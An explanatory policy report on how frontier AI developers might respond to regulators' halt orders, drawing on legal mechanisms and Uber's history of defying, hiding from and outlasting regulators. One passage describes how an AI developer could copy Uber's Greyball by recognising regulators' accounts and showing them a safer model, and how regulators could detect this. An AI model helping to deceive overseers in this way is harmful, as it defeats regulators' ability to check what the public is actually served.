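# Whether frontier AI developers would comply with a regulator's order to halt deployment

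## What a halt order is and what counts as obeying it

A halt order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop offering or using a product, either temporarily or permanently. Health agencies issue them against contaminated drugs, city governments against unlicensed taxis, and courts against many other products and services. Many firms obey. Some carry on, openly or in secret, and some contest the order through their lawyers until the rule changes. The question here is how frontier developers would respond, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It stopped being hypothetical in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was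 switching both off for everyone.

Whether a company has obeyed a halt order depends a good deal on how the terms are defined. Appealing against an order is not necessarily refusing it, and withdrawing the model an official named may not be enough to comply.

### What a developer deploys

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a company computes in a long and expensive training run. Deploying the model means letting people use it. The most familiar way is through an app or website such as ChatGPT. Developers also sell access through a programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. A bank's help desk, for example, may run on a model whose name its customers never see. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also resell models from their own data centres and under their own contracts.

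On all of these routes the model is hosted, meaning it runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, so somebody can cut off access centrally. With open weights, the developer publishes the model file itself, anyone can download and run it, and an order to the developer does not affect copies people have already downloaded. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, with or without a public release.

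An order to stop can mean several things. If a developer pauses a release, it loses time and revenue, but customers keep what they already had. Withdrawing a released model breaks whatever customers have built on it, though the developer keeps the weights and can restore access if the authority relents. Stopping development means ending training and research. A company could fully obey an order that covers only deployment while training the model's successor. Whether an order covers internal use depends on its wording. By Anthropic's account, the June directive covered foreign nationals on the company's own staff.

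### Who gives the order, and what happens if the firm ignores it

Officials can tell a firm to stop in several ways. These differ mainly in how many more steps are needed before a firm that refuses can be penalized.

The weakest way to seek a halt is an informal request, which a firm can decline without immediate legal consequence. Axios reported, as relayed by the technology site 9to5Mac, that before issuing the June directive the Trump administration had tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing its model. That episode is poor evidence of how the company treats orders, because the administration had not yet issued one. Requests can still work when the regulator has stronger powers to fall back on. Firms carry out most recalls of products regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration voluntarily, sometimes after the agency asks, and the agency can seek a seizure or a court order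 against a firm that refuses.

A cease-and-desist letter is a written demand to stop, and punishing a firm for ignoring one usually takes a further legal step. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) describes a typical one. On 16 January 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded that xAI, the developer of the Grok model, stop the creation and distribution of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. He cited sections of the state's civil and penal codes and gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing. If xAI had ignored the letter, it would not have been fined automatically. Bonta would have had to sue or prosecute under those statutes, which already applied to xAI before the letter. The letter's main legal use is as evidence, because a firm that has received one will struggle to plead ignorance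 later.

An agency imposes an administrative suspension on its own authority, by withdrawing a licence or issuing an order under a statute. Many statutes call these "cease and desist" orders, but unlike cease and desist letters, they are legally binding. When they become binding varies widely. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, must normally win or settle an administrative case first. Its order then generally becomes binding 60 days after service, unless the Commission or a court suspends it (FTC, 2025). A firm that continues the prohibited conduct the day after it receives an FTC order has therefore not yet violated it, although the agency can ask a court for a faster, temporary ban while its own case is pending. Once the order is binding, the agency must still sue in a federal district court to collect a penalty for a violation.

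Other agencies can act much faster. Under the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes*, an order against a money-transfer business takes effect when it is served and stays enforceable during the administrative proceeding, so a firm that keeps operating the next day is already in breach. The federal Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has a harsher tool, the temporary denial order. According to its *Penalties*, officials issue these orders without first hearing the company, for up to 180 days at a time, and typically bar it from all exporting. Other businesses that take part in an export transaction with the company also break the law, so its partners have their own reason to stop those transactions.

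An injunction is a court's order to do or stop doing something. Courts issue them in stages: a temporary restraining order for the first days, a preliminary injunction while the case continues, and a permanent injunction at the end. If a firm ignores any of these, whoever obtained the order can ask the judge the next day to hold the firm in contempt.

A criminal prohibition needs no order, since the legislature has already made the conduct an offence. Little may happen the next day, because investigators and prosecutors are slow and have a great deal to prove. The penalties fall on people as well as companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that breaking US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. An authority can also combine these tools. The June directive was an administrative order backed by criminal law, and PYMNTS's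 *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the letter to the company contained a threat of criminal charges.

### Stays, contempt and the duty to obey during an appeal

A firm that thinks a halt order is unlawful can ask a court for a stay, which suspends the order during the legal challenge. A firm that keeps deploying its product under a stay is not disobeying the order. Filing an appeal does not generally suspend the order on its own. If a product may be obsolete in a year, whether it remains on the market during the lawsuit can matter more than who wins, so the first fight over a halt order is often about the stay.

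The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025) describes two forms of contempt, though it covers orders against the government rather than private companies. Civil contempt is meant to coerce. A judge can fine or jail a party until it complies, or make it compensate anyone its disobedience harmed. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and requires a prosecution and trial unless the contempt occurred in the judge's presence. If government lawyers decline to prosecute, the federal rules direct the judge to appoint another attorney. The US Marshals carry out the sanctions, including arrests.

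In the United States, a firm generally may not ignore an injunction, even if it sincerely believes the injunction is void. The leading case involved people with a stronger grievance than a company would have. In April 1963, a state judge in Birmingham, Alabama, forbade civil rights leaders to march without a permit, without giving them notice of the proceeding. Martin Luther King Jr. and others marched anyway on Good Friday and Easter Sunday, and only then asked the judge to dissolve the injunction. He declined to consider whether it was constitutional and sentenced them to five days in jail and a $50 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). The majority relied on a 1922 strike case, which held that parties must obey an injunction "however erroneous the action of the court may be" until a court reverses it. Two years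 after *Walker*, the Court struck down the parade ordinance on which the injunction was based, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (2020).

The rule has limits. The 1967 opinion did not extend it to orders that are "transparently invalid", and it suggested that the marchers' case would have been different if they had first gone to court and met with delay. In 1962, the Court reversed the conviction of a man who had broken a state court's ban on picketing. He had asked the state court to lift the ban before he violated it, arguing that federal labour law had removed that court's power over the matter. This is called preemption, when a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to regulate something. An AI company facing a state injunction might well make the same argument, and its legal position would be much safer if it did so before disobeying.

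Chief Justice Earl Warren objected in dissent that people commonly violate a statute to test it in court, and that the marchers deserved the same treatment. A firm that breaks a statute can usually defend itself by challenging the statute, but a firm that breaks an injunction usually cannot defend itself by challenging the injunction. A firm that breaks an agency's order can sometimes challenge the order in its defense, depending on the law behind it. An authority that expects resistance therefore has good reason to get an injunction early.

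### The range of responses

The terms below describe what a firm does once an authority has told it to stop.

| Response | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Prompt compliance | Stops everything the order covers, by the deadline |
| Over-compliance | Stops more than the order requires |
| Compliance under protest | Stops, while arguing in public or in court that the order is wrong |
| Stalling | Uses appeals, negotiation or partial compliance to keep operating while the order is undecided or unenforced |
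| Concealment | Continues the forbidden activity and hides it from officials |
| Open defiance | Continues the forbidden activity in public |
| Leaving the jurisdiction | Ends its business in the authority's territory and continues elsewhere |
| Outlasting | Holds out, or leaves for a time, until the rule or the authority behind the order changes |

Anthropic's response to the June directive fits two rows at once, over-compliance and compliance under protest. The directive did not order a general public shutdown, according to the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, yet Anthropic shut the models down for everybody and said publicly that it disagreed. The company presented the wider shutdown, however, as the only way to be sure of complying.

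Lawsuits make a firm's response hardest to classify. A firm that sues is complying under protest if it switches its product off and stalling if it leaves the product running, unless it has won a stay, which means it has nothing to obey for now. Stalling begins to turn into open defiance once the order is clearly in force and the firm has no pending motions left to cite. Outlasting is hard to recognise at the time, because until a company returns, leaving a city to make voters miss it looks the same as leaving for good.

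### Two hard cases

Suppose a regulator orders a company to withdraw a model called Alpha because it gives usable help with cyberattacks. The company removes Alpha that evening. A week later it releases Beta, which is Alpha with a little extra training and a new name.

Apple has been litigating a version of this. In 2021 a judge ordered it to let app developers link to outside ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged developers a 27% commission on purchases made through them, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *9th U.S. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld contempt ruling* (2026). The injunction's text did not address commissions, but internal documents showed that Apple had worked out how much friction would make developers give up on the links, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the case. The trial judge found Apple in contempt in April 2025 and barred any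 commission on those purchases. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but sent the total ban on commissions back for revision, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026).

Courts disagree over whether a firm can be in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit". Most federal appeals courts punish only breaches of an order's clear text, reasoning that a party must have fair notice of what the judge forbade. The think tank AEI describes the Ninth Circuit as the only one that also punishes violations of the spirit. That circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to settle the question in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc.*

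A workable test is whether Beta still has the feature the regulator objected to. If the extra training stopped the model from helping with cyberattacks, the company has complied. If the model still helps with them, the company is stalling through partial compliance, however a court might read the order's text. If the company also hides from officials that Beta is Alpha, that is concealment. The test fails when the authority gives no reasons, because the company then cannot know what to fix. Careful drafting would avoid much of this. The June letter, as quoted in the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), required a licence for "Mythos or Fable" models, with no version number in that passage. That wording might well cover a lightly revised Fable, but it would be weaker against the same weights under an entirely new name.

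Suppose a country orders a developer to stop serving people there, and the developer blocks every internet address registered in the country. Within a day, some users regain access through virtual private networks, which make their connections appear to come from somewhere else.

If the order forbids the company to offer its product in the country, blocking connections from there is probably compliance, particularly if the company also refuses local payment cards and phone numbers. Any remaining users are deceiving both the company and the regulator. If the order says that no resident may have access, the same block is only partial compliance. What the company knows also matters. A company is close to concealment if it sees that customers with foreign connections have local billing addresses and keeps charging them, and it is engaged in concealment if its staff advise customers on how to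 disguise their location.

Orders based on nationality are even harder to obey. An order that covers foreign nationals wherever they are, as the June directive did, applies to a French engineer in Ohio but not to an American tourist in Paris, so no location filter can satisfy it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A developer without such controls can ask every customer for proof of citizenship or turn the model off for everyone, and only the shutdown can be done in an evening.

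## Open defiance and concealment by ride-hailing firms

Ride-hailing companies take a share of the fare when passengers order a car through their phone apps. Travis Kalanick co-founded one of them, Uber, in San Francisco in 2009. Between 2010 and 2017, Uber repeatedly kept operating after officials told it to stop, and in several countries it hid its activities from the people who came to enforce the rules. Leaked company records, a city audit and a French criminal case have since exposed much of how it did this. They also help explain why Uber did stop in a few places.

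### Letters and fines in California

Uber began as UberCab, an app for hiring limousines and town cars. In late 2010 it received cease-and-desist letters from the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousine services statewide. According to VentureBeat, the agencies objected that UberCab had no carrier permit, charged by the mile and collected a fee. Mangalindan (2012) reported in *The trials of Uber* that the threatened fines included $5,000 per transaction. At that rate, 10,000 rides would have brought $50 million in fines, about as much as the company had raised from investors by early 2012.

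The company dropped "cab" from its name the next day and kept operating. "Uber's doors are open, and we plan to keep it that way," its chief executive, Ryan Graves, told VentureBeat. He argued that the drivers already held state licences and that Uber merely connected them with passengers. More than a year later, Mangalindan wrote that the new name had so far appeased local regulators, who had demanded a halt.

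The CPUC could be much tougher on small firms. In 2010 it had the telephone service of three unlicensed limousine companies shut off after they ignored staff instructions to stop operating. Losing phone service would hurt a business that takes bookings by phone, but Uber took its bookings through an app.

In November 2012 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) fined Uber and two newer rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, $20,000 each. The CPUC (2012) accused them of operating without proof of liability insurance or workers' compensation cover, and of failing to enrol drivers in state programmes that monitor driving records and test for drugs. Uber (2012) replied that every transport provider it worked with in California had a licence from the commission. Uber had raised more than $50 million, so the fine was less than 0.04% of its funding.

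All three firms kept operating, and the state changed its rules. On 20 December 2012, five weeks after announcing the fines, the CPUC opened a proceeding on how to regulate such services. On 31 January 2013 it signed an agreement with Uber that suspended the company's cease-and-desist notice and fine and let it operate during the proceeding. In return, Uber accepted requirements on insurance and on checks of drivers' driving and criminal records. Lyft and Sidecar reached settlements the same year, according to a footnote in the CPUC decision that followed.

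The CPUC made that decision on 19 September 2013, creating a new legal category, the "transportation network company", for firms that use an app to connect passengers with people driving their own cars. It set 28 rules, including requirements for a state licence, criminal background checks and at least $1 million of insurance cover per incident. By then, Uber had operated for almost three years since the first letters. Lyft and Sidecar had operated for ten months since their fines, part of that time under their settlements.

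Los Angeles sent its own cease-and-desist letters to the three firms in June 2013, warning that drivers without state permits could be arrested and lose their cars. "Anybody could send you a cease-and-desist letter," Kalanick said, according to HuffPost's *LA Cease-And-Desist Letter To Ride-Sharing Apps Highlights Legal Gray Area*. All three firms vowed to keep operating, citing their agreements with the state. Their legal position was reasonable but uncertain. A CPUC spokesman confirmed the agreements but said they required the firms to obey local laws, and that he did not know whether the state or the city had final authority.

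Weak enforcement also made the more cautious competitors less willing to comply. In April 2013 Kalanick publicly described Lyft's use of drivers without commercial licences as "quite aggressive", according to the San Francisco news site 48 Hills. By June, when the Los Angeles letters arrived, Uber was running a similar service. Uber may have had other reasons for the switch, but it is hard for a firm to keep complying while its rivals profit from breaking the rules.

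### Did the old law fit?

Uber argued that taxi law predated phone apps and shielded taxi companies from competition, and that passengers wanted something better. This defence had some merit. Someone started a petition against the Los Angeles letters within hours, and it had more than 5,000 signatures by that evening, HuffPost reported. Some officials had doubts too. In Washington, D.C., the council member who oversaw the taxi commission called its first action against Uber "too quick, too precipitous", according to Mangalindan.

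Regulators answered that a paid ride is the same activity however the passenger orders it. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency argued in its *Reply Comments to Order Instituting Rulemaking* (2013) that hailing a car electronically "does not change the underlying nature of the services". The California Public Utilities Commission was concerned about what would happen to a passenger hurt in a car without proper insurance.

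In its 2013 rules, the CPUC accepted that the services needed their own category, but rejected the idea that the companies were only go-betweens and treated them as passenger carriers under its authority. It also imposed insurance and driver requirements much like those it had accused the firms in 2012 of neglecting.

A poor fit between an old law and a new service is a better reason to change the law than to ignore an order while the law stands, particularly for a company that doubts its own case. While the governments of Thailand and India were trying to shut Uber down, its head of global communications wrote to a colleague that the company was simply illegal. Her message is among the Uber Files, internal records from 2013 to 2017 that the Guardian obtained and shared with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which published its findings in July 2022.

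### Greyball

City inspectors often enforced the rules by catching drivers one at a time. In a Washington sting that Mangalindan described, the chairman of the taxi commission ordered an Uber to the Mayflower Hotel, where inspectors fined the driver $1,650. Such stings work only if officials can order a car like anyone else, and Uber built software to stop them from doing so.

The New York Times revealed the software, called Greyball, on 3 March 2017. Eight weeks later, the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) described in detail how Uber had used it in Portland, Oregon. Uber had launched there in December 2014 without permits. The city sent a cease-and-desist letter and asked a state court to declare the service unlawful. The next day, Uber petitioned to move the case to federal court, where the city then requested a temporary restraining order and an injunction.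 On 5 December, a city official went to a downtown concert hall and booked four Uber rides in half an hour, but all four drivers cancelled.

Uber used Greyball to identify and tag accounts that officials were likely to use. According to Fortune (2017), the signs included locations near enforcement agencies and credit cards that seemed to belong to government workers. When a tagged user asked for a ride, Uber could ignore or cancel the request, or the app could show that no cars were available. The ICIJ found that officials in some countries saw a fake version of the app with phantom cars.

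In Portland, Uber eventually admitted to tagging 17 accounts, and the city traced 16 of them to government officials. The company blocked 29 ride requests between 5 and 19 December 2014. Only three of the tagged users had tried to book a ride. Uber was openly defying the city, which knew it was operating there and was suing over it, but it used the software to hide individual drivers from inspectors and keep them from gathering evidence against those drivers.

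The Portland Bureau of Transportation, relying on the Times, listed Boston, Las Vegas, France, Australia, China and South Korea among the other places where Uber used such methods. The ICIJ reported that Uber also used the fake app in the Netherlands, Belgium, Russia, Bulgaria, Denmark and Spain. In Denmark, staff also discussed blocking the app for anyone near a police station. Portland surveyed 60 American agencies, and 17 replied. Seven suspected that a ride-hailing company had used software to obstruct them, and four said they had evidence, which in one case was only anecdotal. Agencies with suspicions may have been more likely to reply, so these figures do not give a national rate. However, only seven of the 17 collected any data from the companies, so some of the others could easily have missed such obstruction.

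Uber's general counsel had approved Greyball, which was part of a wider programme for excluding people who Uber thought were misusing its service. Lyft told Portland that it had never used anything similar, and the city found no evidence that it had.

The city's auditors also looked for signs that the deception had continued after Uber became legal there in April 2015. They compared street inspections with airport inspections. On the street, inspectors ordered cars through the app, so a company could recognise them and send its best drivers. At the airport, they walked up to waiting cars. A large gap between the two sets of results would have suggested cheating. The auditors found no such gap, but added that this could not prove there had been no deception.

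A developer of a hosted AI model could copy Greyball fairly easily. It could recognise a regulator's account and serve it a safer model, or a notice that the service is closed, while other users keep access to the banned model. A regulator could respond as Portland did, by using accounts that the developer cannot identify and comparing the results with those from its known accounts.

### The kill switch

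Uber used Greyball to thwart inspectors on the street. When officials came to its offices, the company used what insiders called the kill switch, which disconnected office computers from its servers to keep the officials from reaching the files.

When French inspectors visited Uber's Paris office in November 2014, a company lawyer emailed colleagues, "Please kill access now." In March 2015 about 25 police officers raided the same office. Mark MacGann, Uber's chief European lobbyist, reported that staff had cut access immediately and that the police would get little, if anything. When police arrived at the Amsterdam headquarters, Kalanick himself ordered access cut. According to the ICIJ, Uber used the kill switch in at least six countries over nearly a year: France, Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium, India and Hungary. Raids were frequent enough for the company to issue a "Dawn Raid Manual".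 According to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Sun Journal, the manual had 66 bullet points, including an instruction to put regulators in a meeting room without any files.

Kalanick's spokeswoman told the ICIJ that the software protected intellectual property and customers' privacy, deleted nothing, and had the approval of Uber's legal department. But Uber said that, while every company needs a way to lock its devices remotely, nobody should have used one to obstruct legitimate regulators, and that it had not done so since 2017. There is little dispute that Uber cut off the computers during raids, but the spokeswoman and the journalists disagree about why. The messages from the Paris raids fit the journalists' account better.

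### UberPop in France

UberPop was a cheap service in which people without professional licences drove passengers in their own cars. It ran in France from February 2014 to July 2015, according to a case summary from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The Next Web's *Top French Uber executives reportedly arrested over illegal taxi operations* (2015) reported that the service had more than 400,000 users.

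The Justice Ministry's 2016 answer to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 78549* describes how the authorities put pressure on Uber from early on. In 2014 a Paris court fined Uber France €100,000 for deceptively presenting UberPop as car-sharing. Between May 2014 and June 2015, prosecutors in Paris alone opened more than 300 cases against drivers for working illegally as taxis, and officials seized many cars from repeat offenders. Uber kept the service going. Its executives had said they would continue until a court ruled against UberPop, according to Fortune (2015), and the company was challenging the French law before the constitutional court.

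In the last week of June 2015, taxi drivers staged large and sometimes violent protests, and the interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, ordered a ban. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber under fire in France as two executives are arrested*, the protesters also wanted the state to block the app, but officials conceded that only a court could order that. On 29 June police arrested Thibaud Simphal, the head of Uber France, and Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, its manager for Western Europe, on suspicion of running an illegal taxi company and concealing documents. BBC News' *Uber suspends UberPOP in France* reports that Uber suspended UberPop on the evening of 3 July, but the Justice Ministry dates the suspension to 1 July.

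Simphal said at the time that Uber stopped mainly to protect drivers from violence, and a spokeswoman repeated this in 2022. The leaked messages suggest a political bargain as well. In them, Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, told Kalanick that he would amend the law and that Cazeneuve had accepted a "deal". Uber suspended the service later that evening. Cazeneuve told Le Monde, an ICIJ partner, that he had never heard of any deal, and Uber denied there was one.

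The constitutional court rejected Uber's challenge that September, according to The Verge Today. Uber had given up UberPop more than two months before that ruling, which was supposed to settle the dispute.

### Court bans in Germany

UberPop lost in Germany too, where the taxi trade itself sued. In 2014 a Frankfurt court granted a taxi cooperative a temporary nationwide injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 per ride. Uber said it would keep operating and appeal. The court lifted the injunction within weeks because it saw no urgency, so the episode doesn't show how long Uber would have defied it. In March 2015 the same court banned the service in a full judgment, with the same maximum fine per violation, and Uber switched to licensed drivers in Germany.

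A per-ride penalty increases with the number of rides a firm gives, whereas California's single $20,000 fine cost a firm the same however many rides it gave afterward. The San Francisco agency had threatened a per-transaction penalty in 2010, but Uber kept operating.

### What made Uber stop

Modest fines did not make ride-hailing firms comply in California or France. Action against drivers also failed, at least on the scale France attempted. Three hundred prosecutions in a little over a year are serious for the drivers, but a service with 400,000 users can survive them if it can find new drivers. The main penalties, prosecution and car seizure, also fell on people the company did not employ.

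The arrests are the most likely explanation for the French suspension. UberPop had kept operating for a year despite the fine, the prosecutions and the car seizures, but it ended within days of the police taking two managers into custody. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the offence that Cazeneuve had in mind carried up to two years in prison. The effect of the arrests is hard to isolate because the violence, the minister's ban and Macron's message all came within about a week of them. If there was a bargain, the arrests may have strengthened the government's position. Conceding was also easier for Uber because it kept UberX, a separate and more popular service, running in France.

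Uber agreed to stop operating in Portland at 11:59 p.m. on 21 December 2014, while the city's request for an injunction was pending. The city had arrested no one. The Portland Bureau of Transportation attributes the halt to the litigation. If the court had granted the injunction, Uber would have risked contempt by continuing to operate. The city also set up a task force on new rules, and Uber returned with a permit four months later, on 24 April 2015. Uber may have stopped as much to get a permit as to avoid contempt.

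Apple had more power over Uber than any of these cities did. In 2014 it discovered that Uber was tracking iPhones even after their owners had deleted the app, which broke Apple's privacy rules, and it threatened to bar Uber from the iPhone. Willamette Week's *Report on Uber Executive Shows What Portland Regulators Are Up Against* (2017) noted that a ban could have destroyed the business. Access to the iPhone was a point of control, meaning something a firm needs to operate and somebody else can withhold. Apple could withhold it without catching any drivers. The French government wanted the same power over UberPop but would have had to ask a court for it.

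Legalising the service gave California a power over Uber that it had lacked in 2012, because the company now had a licence the state could suspend. In January 2016 the CPUC found an Uber subsidiary in contempt for failing to report required data fully and on time. It imposed a $7.6 million penalty, 380 times the 2012 fine, and gave the company 30 days to pay or have its licence suspended.

Political help could weaken even a formal order. In October 2015, after clashes with taxi drivers, police authorities in Marseille suspended UberX in the city centre and around the airport and railway station. MacGann texted Macron, who promised to look into it personally. That evening, the head of the local police began to back down. Twelve days later, a revised order applied only to unlicensed drivers. The authorities denied any pressure from Macron's ministry, but an internal Uber update credited "intense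 pressure from Uber", according to the ICIJ.

### What happened to those responsible

The penalties were late and small. In June 2016 a Paris court fined Uber €800,000, Gore-Coty €30,000 and Simphal €20,000, and suspended half of each fine. It imposed no prison sentences and refused the prosecutor's request to bar the two men from managing any company for five years. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2023, 24 News HD reported in *Top French court upholds Uber fine for illegal service*. Taxi drivers also won compensation from Uber in the Paris appeal court that year. According to WIPO, the highest court confirmed in that case in 2025 that damages can reflect the unfair advantage a firm gained. It added that a firm owes only moral damages if it proves its competitors lost nothing.

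Portland closed its Greyball inquiry in September 2017 without finding further wrongdoing, according to Willamette Week's *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber Without Any Findings of Further Wrongdoing* (2017), and it imposed no fine. Its auditors had recommended changing the city code to say clearly that a company could lose its permit for deceiving officials. The US Justice Department had reportedly opened its own investigation in May 2017, according to The Drive's *Uber Used 'Greyball' Software to Evade 16 Government Officials, Portland Probe Finds*.

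Kalanick resigned as chief executive in 2017, when investors were worried about Uber's workplace culture, including allegations of sexual harassment and discrimination. He stayed on the board until the end of 2019. By 2022, according to the ICIJ, Gore-Coty was running Uber's food delivery business and Simphal was the company's global head of sustainability.

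## Stalling and outlasting by appeals, withdrawals and new laws

Ride-hailing firms also had legal ways of dealing with halt orders. Uber stalled in London by appealing twice against the loss of its licence and keeping its cars on the road while the courts decided. Uber and Lyft outlasted the city of Austin, Texas, by leaving for a year until the state removed the rule they disliked. In California, they used a stay to keep operating until voters changed the law. A firm that stalls may still end up complying, as Uber largely did in London, but a firm that outlasts an order no longer has to comply with it.

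### Uber's London licence

Anyone who takes bookings for private hire cars in London needs an operator's licence from Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. TfL must be satisfied that the applicant is "fit and proper" to hold one. Uber's first licence ran for the usual five years, but TfL and the courts then granted the company much shorter ones.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
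| 31 May 2012 | TfL grants a five-year licence |
| 26 May 2017 | TfL grants four months while it makes inquiries |
| 22 September 2017 | TfL refuses to renew, and Uber appeals |
| 26 June 2018 | The Chief Magistrate grants 15 months |
| 24 September 2019 | TfL grants two months |
| 25 November 2019 | TfL refuses again, and Uber appeals |
| 28 September 2020 | A district judge grants 18 months |
| March 2022 | TfL grants 30 months |

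Uber's cars kept running throughout because of section 26 of the *Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998*. Under that section, a licensing decision that would make a lawful business unlawful has no effect until the time for appealing runs out or the appeal ends, so Uber never had to ask a court for a stay. The Act lets TfL suspend, vary or revoke a licence with immediate effect for public safety, but this power does not cover a refusal to renew. TfL could perhaps have revoked the licence before it expired, if it was prepared to defend that as urgent. The first refusal had no practical effect for nine months and the second for ten.

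The form of the appeal also helped a company that was willing to reform. The magistrates' court reheard the application from the beginning, using evidence up to the day of the hearing. It had to decide whether Uber was fit at that point, so TfL could lose even if its refusal had been right when it was made. TfL acknowledged in its announcement of the second refusal, *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019), that Uber might make changes in time to show them to a magistrate.

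In 2017 Uber suggested that TfL had "caved in" to special interests, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018), an account from the chambers of TfL's barristers. Uber also started a petition that drew almost a million signatures. The Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, replied in *Mayor responds to Uber petition* (2017) that TfL had made the decision independently. By the following June Uber had reversed its approach. Its lawyers wrote in the *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018) that the company "now fully accepts that the Decision was justified", expressed regret for the petition campaign and asked for a licence of only 18 months.

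TfL had complained that Uber misled it about how bookings worked, had not been open about its Greyball software, and failed to report alleged crimes by drivers properly. It also objected to the online service that some drivers had used to get medical certificates. Before the 2018 hearing Uber made these changes, among others:

- It replaced the head of its UK business and appointed three independent directors to the London company's board, one of them as chair. Globally, Dara Khosrowshahi had already succeeded Kalanick as chief executive.
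- It rewrote the London company's articles of association to make the directors responsible for keeping the licence.
- It adopted a policy on reporting alleged crimes to the police.
- It banned staff worldwide from tagging accounts to thwart enforcement, a step it had taken in April 2017, before the refusal.
- It hired a law firm to check independently whether its new procedures worked.

The Chief Magistrate, Emma Arbuthnot, granted Uber a 15-month licence and made it pay TfL's costs. She attached conditions that Uber and TfL had largely worked out beforehand. Uber had to produce an independently verified report every six months and give 28 days' notice of changes to its operating model, according to TfL's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* (2019).

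The second refusal concerned new failures. A flaw in Uber's app had let people put their own photographs on other drivers' accounts and collect passengers under those drivers' names. Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020) found that 24 people had done this over 14,788 trips. Other drivers had worked without proper insurance, and two of them alone had taken more than 1,400 bookings. Consultants hired by TfL judged that Uber's controls on software changes were below the standard it should have met.

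Uber responded by tightening its software testing, adding a second review of every driver document, and arranging for more insurers to send documents to it directly. Two consultancies, one working for Uber and the other for TfL, concluded that Uber had closed the gaps. Its regulatory breaches fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020. The London taxi drivers' association alleged that Uber had covered up the photo fraud. The judge, Tanweer Ikram, rejected that allegation but found that Uber had mishandled the problem and given TfL the false impression that it was fixed. TfL's licensing director still thought it was too early to be confident in the changes. The judge granted Uber an 18-month licence and ordered it to pay £374,770 in costs.

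TfL never stopped Uber from operating, but it got much of what it wanted from the company. The short licences probably helped, because Uber soon had to prove itself again. *How Uber Navigated Three Licensing Appeals in London and Won*, by Hogan Lovells, the law firm that represented Uber, presents the outcome as a success for Uber and quotes TfL's 2022 finding that many of Uber's systems "go beyond those deployed by the majority" of operators. In 2024 Uber received another 30 months, to March 2027, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027* (2024).

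The delay exposed passengers to some risk. During the second appeal, a data failure allowed two drivers to make three trips after their insurance certificates had expired. Three trips is a small number, but a regulator worried about a rare and very serious harm could not so easily accept ten months of continued operation.

### Leaving Austin

Uber and Lyft started their cheaper services in Austin in 2014 without permission, and the city legalised them within months under temporary rules. In December 2015 the council passed permanent rules requiring drivers to have fingerprint background checks, as taxi drivers already did. The companies argued that they already screened drivers and that fingerprinting would discourage too many people from signing up. Their supporters argued that fingerprint records discriminated against people of color.

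A petition with more than 25,000 certified signatures forced the council to either adopt weaker rules or hold a vote, and it chose a vote. Proposition 1, the companies' proposal, would have removed the fingerprint requirement and relaxed other rules, such as one against picking up passengers in a traffic lane. Both companies said they would stop operating if it failed.

About 56% of voters sided with the council on 7 May 2016, with 48,673 votes against Proposition 1 and 38,539 for it (Texas Tribune, 2016). By then the companies had spent more than $8 million, while the main opposition group had raised and spent about $125,000 (Austin Monitor, 2016). Later accounts, including King (2017) in *The Texas Hammer*, put the companies' spending above $10 million, or about $260 for each vote they won. Mark Littlefield, a pollster who opposed the measure, told King that the companies might have won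 if they had spent only $1 million.

Uber and Lyft left Austin on 9 May. This fully complied with the law, since they no longer had drivers there to fingerprint. It was also a way to put pressure on the city, but several smaller apps moved in and accepted the fingerprint rule. The most successful, a nonprofit called RideAustin, had provided a million rides by March 2017 and was breaking even.

Uber's conduct in Houston weakened the companies' case. Houston also required fingerprints, and Lyft left over the rule in 2014. Uber threatened to leave but never did. Before the 2017 Super Bowl, the city agreed to process drivers' applications faster but kept the requirement. Uber could evidently operate under the rule, at least in a market as large as Houston.

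The companies then turned to the state legislature, where they had also lobbied in 2015 after leaving San Antonio over its rules. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that they were spending as much as $1 million on more than three dozen lobbyists that year. In 2017, House Bill 100 took the power to regulate ride-hailing away from cities. The Texas House of Representatives' *Witness List* (2017) shows Uber and Lyft supporting the bill at a committee hearing. Austin, Houston, Dallas, San Antonio and El Paso opposed it, as did two rival apps, Fasten and Get Me. A company that had obeyed the fingerprint rule stood to lose its advantage if the state abolished the rule.

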